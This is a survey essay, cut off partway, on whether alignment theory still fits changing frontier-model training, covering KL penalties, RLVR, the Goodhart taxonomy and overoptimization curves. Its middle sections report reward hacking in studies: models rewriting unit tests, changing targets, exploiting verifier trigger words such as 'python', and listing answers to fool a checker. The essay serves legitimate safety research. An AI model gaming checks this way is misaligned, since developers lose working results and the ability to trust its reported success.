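# Whether theoretical alignment results survive changes in how frontier models are trained

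## How training changed, and what it means for a theoretical result to survive

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers want. Theoretical researchers in the field write down a simplified model of an AI system and how it learns, then prove something about the model, for example that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, or that optimizing an imperfect measure of success hard enough eventually does harm. Many of the best-known results date from between 2016 and the early 2020s. Since then, the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models have changed their standard way of training several times, but alignment papers still cite the older theorems.

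This is a slightly odd situation. A theorem cannot become false because engineers changed their methods. It can stop being about anything people build, though, and nothing in the proof will show when that has happened. So asking whether a result has survived means asking four things, and a result can pass on one and fail on another:

- Is it still true? A generalization bound (a guarantee about errors on unseen data) that puts a network's error rate below 150% is true and always will be, and it tells nobody anything.
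- Do its assumptions still describe training? An analysis in which a penalty holds the model near its starting point fits the chatbots of 2022. It does not fit much of the mathematics training of 2025, where several laboratories set that penalty to zero.
- Does it still predict what people observe? Experiments in 2022 found that quality first rises and then falls as training pushes on a learned score. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an early recipe for the company's conversational model peaked and then collapsed as the model exploited its learned score.
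- Do practitioners still use it? The derivation behind direct preference optimization, a 2023 method for learning from comparisons, is as sound as ever, but most leading laboratories seem to have dropped the method.

The second and third questions need separate answers. If a result's assumptions no longer describe training but its prediction keeps coming true, then either the proof assumed more than it needed or the prediction is right by luck, and finding out which takes further work. The answer to the fourth question is weak evidence on its own. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who worked on training recipes at the Allen Institute for AI, points out that Nvidia kept an old-style human-feedback stage in one of its 2026 models after most others had dropped it, and got large gains from it. He suspects that some changes in recipes follow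 fashion more than careful comparison.

### Policies, rewards and distance

A policy is the rule by which a model chooses what to do. A language model's policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over possible responses $y$ given a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, something scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

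Those scores are the proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers want, and nobody observes it in full. A proxy reward can come from a game's scoreboard, a program that checks answers, or a reward model, which is a second neural network that developers train to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing what the designers wanted.

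Much of the theory also needs a measure of how far training has moved the policy from where it began. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$, on a given prompt,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one good and one bad, and the starting policy picks each half the time. If training raises the probability of the good one to 90%, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the starting policy had given the good response only a 1% chance, reaching the same 90% would give a divergence of about 3.82 nats. If it had given the good response no chance, the divergence would be infinite. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping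 them in the first case gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37.

The starting point matters so much because of coverage, the probability that the starting policy, or the training data, already gives to good responses. In *Lecture 5* of a course on these methods, Lambert uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, as a practical measure of coverage. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@100 of about 63%, so 100 attempts would usually produce a correct solution to learn from.

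The simplest way to optimize a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. It draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This multiplies the probability of any response by at most $n$, so the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $\ln n$ nats, or 2.77 nats for sixteen draws. It also cannot pick a response that the starting policy never produces.

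### From game-playing agents to merged specialists

Frontier training has gone through roughly five recipes since 2016.

| Period | Source of the reward | Starting policy | Limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019: agents from scratch | Game score or other signal from the environment | Random network | None overall; some algorithms cap each update |
| 2022: RLHF | Reward model fitted to human comparisons | Pretrained model, fine-tuned on demonstrations | KL penalty for leaving the starting policy |
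| 2023–2024: direct preference optimization, AI feedback | Comparisons, more and more of them from AI | Much the same | The same penalty, inside the loss function |
| 2025: RLVR | Answer checkers and unit tests | Stronger pretrained model, sometimes with no fine-tuning | Often no KL penalty; caps on each update |
| 2026: agents, rubrics, distillation | Tests and AI judges, then the probabilities of teacher models | Model with agent data already in its training | Varies; in distillation, a pull towards the teachers |

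In the first period, the leading examples were game players. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) began with random weights and learned chess, shogi and Go from the results of games against itself. Popular algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) limited the size of each update for stability, but nothing kept the final policy close to the initial one, since random play was not worth preserving. It was therefore natural to model an AI system as an agent that maximizes a given reward in a given environment, as the theorems on power-seeking do.

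Language models changed the starting policy first. A pretrained model has learned to predict an enormous amount of text, so it already writes fluently and knows a good deal before any reward arrives. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, take OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022 as the canonical recipe of this second period. OpenAI fine-tuned the pretrained model on demonstrations that people had written, fitted a reward model to human comparisons of responses, and then ran PPO against the reward model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the name for the reward-model and optimization steps together. In its standard form the last step looks for the policy that maximizes

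$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The penalty has two jobs. It protects the fluency and knowledge in $\pi_0$, and it keeps the policy among responses like those that people actually compared, where the reward model has some claim to be accurate. For a theorist this was convenient: the leash was part of the objective, and its length was a number one could plot.

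Direct preference optimization (DPO) is derived from the same formula. The policy that maximizes the expression above satisfies $\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the reward equals $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Reward models usually assume that the probability of a person preferring response $a$ to response $b$ depends only on the difference $r(a)-r(b)$. The constant therefore cancels, and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or fresh samples during training. The proxy is still present, but implicit in the policy, and $\beta$ and $\pi_0$ still limit how far the policy can move.

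Meta's Llama 3 (July 2024) combined this with something close to best-of-n. Lambert and Timbers report that in each of six rounds, Meta sampled several responses per prompt, filtered them with a reward model, fine-tuned on those that remained and then applied DPO, with no online reinforcement learning. Much of the signal that theorists still call "human feedback" also no longer came directly from humans. Anthropic had shown in 2022 that a model could replace human raters by comparing responses against written principles, and by 2025 the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 built its preference pairs by matching a larger model's responses with a smaller one's, as Timbers describes on Interconnects.

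The next change was to the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes it. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of a model asked to add up the primes below 20. The program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests. The first successful deployments of RLVR were OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025. One version of R1 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations in between.

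DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), clearly shows the dependence on coverage. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them all and compares each score with the group's average. If every response fails, every score equals the average and the group provides no training signal. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of sixteen contain no success. According to Lambert, developers therefore tend to keep problems that the model already solves in roughly 20 to 80% of attempts. Lambert also notes evidence that this kind of training only became viable with the base models of about 2024 onwards.

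Developers largely dropped the KL penalty at the same time. Lambert reports that they usually set its coefficient $\beta$ to zero for mathematics problems with a single response, reasoning that a verifiable reward is hard to over-optimize. They kept caps on how much each update may change the probability of a word, which limit how fast the model moves but not how far it moves in total. Lambert adds that the penalty is gradually returning in long agentic runs, for stability.

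### The recipes of 2026

In agentic training the model works inside a software environment, where it runs commands, edits files and reads the results, often for a long time before any reward arrives. LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes about 120,000 coding tasks of this kind, with unit tests as the reward. In Reflection's large run, about one training step in five used at least one attempt that had taken more than six hours. Waiting for the slow attempts would have left the hardware idle, so the company kept updating the model while attempts were still in progress. As a result, the sampled text came from policies on average five versions old. Textbook analyses in which a model learns from its own current behaviour leave out this delay.

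Many agentic tasks have no clean test of success, and rubric rewards fill the gap. A rubric is a list of criteria, and an AI judge decides which of them a response meets. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes a typical version: the main criteria carry weights of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by severity, certain errors count as penalties, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, with a floor at zero. LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) combines the two sources for some of its coding tasks by multiplication,

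$$R = R^{\text{test}} \cdot S^{\text{solution}} \cdot S^{\text{behaviour}},$$

so that code that fails its tests earns nothing whatever the judge thinks of it, and code that passes with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.4.

Another change is that laboratories train several specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one student. Lambert and Timbers explain that mixing mathematics, coding and agentic tasks in one run eventually trades one ability off against another, and that separate teams can work on separate specialists in parallel. The student writes its own responses, and training pushes its probabilities at each token towards those of the relevant teacher by minimizing another KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$.

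In RLHF, the KL term kept the policy near its starting point while the reward pulled it away, but in distillation the KL term itself moves the policy, toward a different model. A theorem that assumes a small KL divergence from the starting policy therefore can't rely on a small KL divergence from a teacher, which may itself be far from that starting policy. The median KL divergence of 0.00022 nats per token in the *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't measure distance from the start either, because it compares the policy that generated the text with the slightly newer one in training. Distillation does sometimes include a constraint similar to the one in RLHF. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 included a frozen copy of the student among its teachers, to limit drift.

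The laboratories' own reports mostly support the survey. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers. But the pattern has several exceptions. The survey lists Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) merges its specialists by combining their weights. Xiaomi, where multi-teacher distillation began, had returned by October to one large mixed run, followed by distillation to broaden the result.

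Reinforcement learning still uses learned, fallible proxies, although their form has changed. Lambert's remark on Interconnects that reward models are no longer its key target therefore needs more qualification. DeepSeek replaced the kind of reward model that outputs a single number with a language model that reasons through a rubric. Reflection's main reward for conversation was also a generative judge, which compared each response with a fixed reference answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) still optimizes a conventional reward model in one of its stages.

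Reflection's work also bears on the starting policy, which has more influence over the outcome than the older models of learning allowed for. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of responses, and its reward stands $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* derives an approximate rule for the log-odds $L$ of the behaviour under GRPO,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,p(1-p),$$

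with $c$ a constant of the training set-up. A behaviour present in 1% of responses gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one present in half of them, and an absent behaviour never gets going. Reflection fitted $c$ on a single run. A companion equation for the reward itself then predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, against 0.46 for a prediction from pass@k alone. The company met the problem directly when it wanted the model to decline questions it could not answer. The model almost never declined, so there was nothing to reinforce, and Reflection first had to fine-tune it on a set of examples of which about two thirds were refusals to guess.

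### What stayed the same

Developers have kept optimizing a measurable score throughout these changes. This is true even of distillation, although Reflection used no external reward on the student's responses. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes the method as reinforcement learning in which the reward for each word is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, and most of the teachers learned their skills through training on the usual kinds of reward.

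The gap between proxy and true reward has also persisted, including when a program computes the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that when Xiaomi asked a model to repair an old copy of the testing library pytest, the model installed a later release and looked up the fix. Confirmed cases of such exploits stayed below 2% of attempts in the final runs, after a separate agent had repeatedly searched for loopholes and engineers had closed them. Reflection dropped a five-level reward for calibrated answers because the model had learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording.

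The older theory centers on a policy trained to raise a number that stands in for what people want, and that still describes training in 2026. The assumption that the scoring method stays fixed during training is harder to defend. Reflection revised its judges' rubrics mid-run as the model found new hacks, and at DeepSeek the policy itself is the judge, learning to grade while it learns to answer.

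## The taxonomy of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. People now usually quote a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version gives a mechanism, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms.

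The taxonomy's setting is general enough to cover schools and central banks as well as machine learning. A "regulator" has a goal but can't observe it directly, so it acts on a metric instead. In the simplest case, it accepts only states of the world where the metric exceeds some threshold. In model training, the regulator is the developer, the states are responses, the metric is the proxy reward and the goal is the true reward. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between metric and goal collapse. Almost none of this depends on how a model is trained, so it is hard to see how a new training method could break the taxonomy, but the same generality makes it unclear what the taxonomy rules out.

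### Regressional: selecting for luck

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the true value plus noise, so selecting for high proxy scores selects for positive noise as well as high true value.

Let $X$ be the true reward of a response, $Z$ the error, and $\hat X = X + Z$ the proxy. Suppose that $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. Then $X$ and $\hat X$ are jointly normal, and the expected value of one given the other is a straight line with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(X,\hat X)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat X)$. Independence makes the covariance equal to $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ and the variance of the proxy equal to $\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)$. This gives the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use for this variant:

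$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\bigl(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr).$$

If the true reward and the proxy's error both have mean zero and have equal variances, the expected true reward is half the proxy score, so a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5. In best-of-n sampling from a language model, with both variances equal to 1, the response with the highest proxy score out of sixteen has an average proxy score of about 2.5 and an average true reward of about 1.25. Picking by true reward would have given an average of about 1.77.

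The fraction always lies between zero and one. Each extra point of proxy score therefore adds something to the expected true reward, if less than it promises. This variant alone can disappoint a developer, but it can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues drew the obvious conclusion when the true reward in their own experiments rose and then fell: either the noise broke these assumptions or another variant was at work. (The shape of the noise does matter, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that heavy-tailed errors can make further optimization harmful.)

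Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, treats it as the easiest variant to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". Both are right. The formula above is the Bayesian correction, and it removes the disappointment by lowering the forecast. It improves the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. A response that scores 3 with error variance 1 has an expected value of 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 with error variance 0.25 has an expected value of 2, so a Bayesian picks the second. If every score is equally noisy, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged and recovers none of the lost quality.

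### Extremal, causal and adversarial

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes responses into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The proxy may have been a simplification that was accurate enough over the range people observed, or the world itself may behave differently at the extreme, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Gao and colleagues give an example from language models: if longer answers are always better in the data used to fit a reward model, the reward model scores longer answers higher without limit, and training then lengthens answers beyond the point where extra length improves them.

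In the causal variant, the metric is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, and the regulator intervenes on the metric instead of on something that affects the goal. Suppose informative answers tend to be long and good. A reward model may then treat length as a sign of quality, and training produces longer answers that aren't more informative.

Overlong answers can result from either variant. To find out which is responsible, researchers could pad ordinary answers with additional material, staying within the usual range of lengths, and ask people to rate them. If the ratings don't change, length never caused quality. If they rise and then level off at greater lengths, the relationship was real but held only over a limited range of lengths.

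Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In one version, the agent knows which metric the regulator will use and corrupts it. In the other, the "cobra effect", the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding the snakes. In this version, Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The agent then changes some cause of the metric that the regulator had not noticed or that had always been constant. A coding model that rewrites its own unit tests is a close match. Passing the tests was good evidence of working code as long as nobody changed the test file.

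Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart are mechanisms by which a metric and its goal diverge. The last category, adversarial Goodhart, identifies another agent as the cause of the divergence. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this agent can work through any of the other three mechanisms.

### Random errors in a verifier

RLVR came more than six years after the taxonomy, and many researchers expected its proxy to match the goal closely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and their consequences. Their main finding is that the structure of the errors matters more than their frequency. Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. One audit found that four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Unit tests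 mostly err by accepting wrong programs.

The formula for normal noise doesn't apply to rewards of 0 and 1, but it has a simple counterpart. Suppose a fraction $p$ of responses is correct, and the verifier accepts a wrong response with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, regardless of anything else about the response. The average reward is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + Jp, \qquad J = 1 - a - b.$$

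As long as $J$ is positive, the average reward can rise only if accuracy rises. This is the regressional result again, with $J$ in place of the shrinkage factor. Unlike that factor, $J$ can be negative, which happens when a wrong answer is more likely to be accepted than a correct one. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, finds that a positive $J$ scales the speed of learning, so noise only slows it. A $J$ of zero leaves the policy drifting, and a negative $J$ reverses learning and makes the policy collapse.

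Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested this sort of noise on mathematics problems. They picked questions at random and reversed the rewards for every response to them, so training favoured wrong answers on those questions. With 40% of questions reversed, $J$ is only 0.2, but Qwen-2.5-7B still rose from about 5% on the MATH-500 benchmark to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Training failed at 50%, where $J$ is zero.

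So far this agrees with the formula. But Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% with only 30% of questions reversed. $J$ was 0.4, so the model should only have learned more slowly. Lv and colleagues attribute the drop to its weaker reasoning before training. Whatever the cause, nothing in the regressional model distinguishes the two networks.

Some of the apparent tolerance to noise in Lv and colleagues' results may come from what Qwen models already knew. They tested a model from the same family as Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards* reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, even though a random reward has a $J$ of zero and should teach the model nothing. Gupta and Joshi list several competing explanations, including that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each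 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further and calls the findings of noise tolerance invalid. Gupta and Joshi think most of this dispute arises because the two sides studied different kinds of noise. The wrong labels in that paper were the model's own wrong answers, which are very different from labels flipped at random. The average score across five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when these answers made up 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them.

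### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used addition and subtraction of decimals, where answers are easy to verify exactly, and added one kind of error to the verifier at a time. A random error depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on something in the question or the response, so a policy can learn to produce or avoid it. The results below are pass@1 on new problems after training, in percent.

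| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did fairly little harm to Qwen, but they lowered OLMo's performance by up to 13.5 points in a run of fixed length, so the claim that "random noise only delays learning" is a little too optimistic. Still, one word did far more damage than any random error.

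The binary formula treated $a$, the chance of accepting a wrong answer, as a constant. Once the error has a trigger that the policy can produce, the policy can raise $a$, and the average reward can approach 1 while accuracy goes to zero.

The trigger "python" harmed arithmetic much more than "Certainly" did because the models learned a whole style of answer along with the word. A response that opens with "Certainly" continues with ordinary arithmetic, most of it correct. A response with "python" in it contains code that the model can't run, followed by an invented output, so training reinforced a way of answering that got the sums wrong. Once every response in a group contains the trigger, they all earn the same reward, and training has no signal to restore the arithmetic.

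Egashira and colleagues turned this into a quantity that one can measure before training. For a trigger $t$, take the responses that contain it and average their advantage $A^*$, which is how far each response's reward stands above or below its group's average when the exact verifier does the scoring:

$$C(t) = \mathrm{mean}\,\{\,A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\,\}.$$

A negative $C(t)$ means that responses with the trigger tend to be worse than their neighbours. They then trained 51 models with different three-word phrases as triggers. "Reason step by" had a $C$ of $-0.13$ and appeared in 12.8% of initial responses. Rewarding it drove the final true reward down to 0.02, and the model kept repeating its instructions. "Let me verify" had a similar $C$ of $-0.14$ but appeared in only 5.9% of responses, and that model finished at 0.89, about as well as with no error. "To the result" was frequent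 and had a positive $C$ of 0.27, and rewarding it led to a plateau at 0.68.

So the starting policy matters again. A false positive that it rarely produces, and that goes with bad answers, tends to die out before training can amplify it. In one run with a fine-tuned Qwen model, the word "python" never appeared during training, and planting the error made almost no difference. Unreliable triggers were also safer. When "python" worked only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it.

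A verifier's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well training will go. In another experiment, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. Training still came out worse, probably because the one-sided error kept pushing the model to overestimate or underestimate. A verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English was wrong about nearly all correct responses at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved roughly as usual.

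These experiments used small models on a toy task, with errors that the researchers chose. A repeat with a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern, which eases the concern about model size but doesn't show that real checkers' errors can be triggered in the same way.

### Loopholes in more realistic checkers

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies a checker with a more natural fault. Models receive descriptions of some trains and their carriages, along with which trains go east, and must propose a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests whether the rule gives the right label for each train. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of looking for a rule. Such a list labels every train correctly but doesn't explain why any of them goes east.

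To catch answers that only list names, the researchers renamed the trains and carriages and checked each answer again. The list fails after the renaming, while a general rule, such as one about red cars, still works. GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest problems. GPT-5 Mini took it on none of the 1,000 problems at low reasoning effort and on more than 80 at high effort. A few answers wrote the list in the form of a rule, defining an eastbound train as one that has this carriage, or that one, and so on.

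None of the models without RLVR took the shortcut, but this doesn't establish that RLVR causes it. The training methods of the GPT-5 models are presumed rather than known, and two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR never took the shortcut either. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in the checker. With the ordinary checker, the checker's reward and the reward after renaming moved together until about step 250. The checker's reward then kept climbing while the reward after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the renaming checker, there was almost no gap.

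*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, gives the model a way to tamper with the test. Its environment is built around an arithmetic game in which the model might have to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can answer $3 \times 5 + 7$, but it can also change the target to 15 and answer $3+5+7$, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The training reward depends on the test, while the researchers separately check the answer against the original problem.

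When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly, two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including about 1.2% that passed by cheating, though nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80 to 90% of attempts at their peak during training, and in more than 96% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and ran the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero.

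The examples also affected which cheat a model used. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always shifted the target. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B nearly always disabled the test. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after the same fine-tuning, and Khalifa and colleagues can only speculate about why. The same model handled random errors very badly in Lv and colleagues' work, so robustness to one kind of error doesn't seem to carry over to the other.

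Not every systematic error leads to gaming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied false positives already present in an existing suite of programming tests, rather than ones planted by researchers. According to Gupta and Joshi, these inflated the training reward by about 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the false positives did not multiply over 800 steps. A plausible reason is that each leak was specific to one task, so no single trick worked everywhere the way "python" did.

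### Who counts as an adversary

Under the 2018 definitions, a model rewriting its test seems to be a cobra effect, because the developers offered an incentive and the model changed something they had assumed would stay fixed. That makes it adversarial, provided that a model in training counts as a separate agent rather than just the developers' own optimization tool. Manheim and Garrabrant did not need to settle this, since their agents were mostly people.

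Later papers define the adversarial variant differently. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy, which leaves out the regulator's part in causing the gaming. Gao and colleagues say it occurs when "the policy actively manipulates the proxy", and they did not expect to see it in their experiments because their models weren't powerful enough. A 3-billion-parameter model has since edited its own target to earn reward. Either such manipulation requires much less capability than they thought, or they had something more deliberate in mind. Khalifa and colleagues would presumably favour the second reading, because they think a loophole is enough for reward hacking to occur without a hidden agenda.

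*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant but nearly reverses the original usage of "adversarial". It reserves the term for inputs that somebody designs to make a system fail, and contrasts these with exploitation that emerges from the model's own optimization. Under this definition, a policy that rewrites its tests would not be adversarial. If a laboratory reports finding no adversarial Goodhart, readers therefore need to know which definition it used.

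### Does the taxonomy predict anything?

A sceptic could say that the taxonomy only classifies failures after they have happened, and that it can fit any result. The shortcut with the trains could be extremal, because training moved the policy to a kind of answer for which correct labels no longer indicate a rule. It could be causal, because the policy produced the labels without what normally produces them. It could also be adversarial, if the policy is an agent. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and describe the list as "at least" four mechanisms.

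This is mostly right, but the regressional variant is an exception. Under that variant, the expected true reward cannot fall as the proxy rises, so Gao and colleagues could rule it out as the whole explanation of their results. The same argument works for RLVR. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, random errors with a positive $J$ cannot make pass@1 fall from about 20% before training to 0.6%. Some other variant must be involved, but the taxonomy does not determine which one.

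The 2018 taxonomy contained the ideas needed to predict that random errors and exploitable ones would have different effects. Independent noise lowers quality somewhat but does no worse, while an agent with an incentive looks for a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked. "Python" fits the second description remarkably well, but explaining a known case is easier than predicting it. Early experiments on verifier errors mostly flipped rewards at random and concluded that errors only slow training down. Egashira and colleagues corrected this without citing the taxonomy, starting instead from the observation that real verifiers don't err at random.

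The taxonomy also lacks the variables that turned out to decide the outcome: how often the starting policy produces a trigger, and whether responses with the trigger are better or worse than the rest. Without them, it can't distinguish a plateau from a collapse. If the leaky programming tests had ruined the model, that result would have fitted the taxonomy as well as the harmless outcome did. The taxonomy therefore accommodates the distinction between random and exploitable errors, but it did not predict when an error would be exploitable.

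The taxonomy's categories have lasted because they are defined without reference to a training method. The regressional formula is more definite, and its weak point is the assumption of independence. That assumption held up reasonably well under both PPO and GRPO when the errors were coin flips. It fails whenever the policy can influence the error, which was already possible with the reward models of 2022.

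A more predictive account has to include the policy and how it learns. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tries to provide one by deriving conditions under which following the gradient raises the verifier's reward but lowers correctness, and further conditions under which a correction based on audits of some responses reverses the damage. The predictions from these conditions could be wrong for a particular training run. Gupta and Joshi, whose search covered studies published up to September 2026, still rank the lack of a theory of exploitable errors for GRPO-style training as the largest gap in the field.

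## Curves that describe reward overoptimization

The Goodhart taxonomy classifies the ways a proxy can fail, but it doesn't show how far a developer can optimize a proxy before doing harm. Gao and colleagues set out to measure that in 2022, when RLHF with a learned reward model was the standard training method. They studied overoptimization, the stage at which further increases in the proxy reward lower the true reward. Researchers working on quite different training methods still compare their results with the curves from that study.

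### The 2022 experiments

Plotting the true reward throughout training would have taken a great many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a model. Their "gold" standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

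One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model also scored it well. Out of a hundred, the proxy's highest-scoring response was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results from a single question are noisy, though. Out of 30,000 responses, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

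Averaged over many questions, the gold score followed a smooth curve. Write $K$ for the KL divergence from the starting policy and $d=\sqrt{K}$ for its square root, and shift the scores so that the starting policy averages zero. Gao and colleagues then fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the curve's initial rise, and $\beta$ controls how it bends downwards. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient of the same name.) Both values depend on the method and the proxy.

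Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the gold score peaks at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta = 0$, so it peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a gain of $\beta d^*$. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting value at $2d^*$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve does so at $e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

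In best-of-n, the distance follows from the number of draws. If no two responses tie, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve peaks at $d=2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 draws. The gain disappears completely only at 16 nats, after about 24 million draws, so a developer could easily take more draws than are useful but would struggle to take enough to do real damage.

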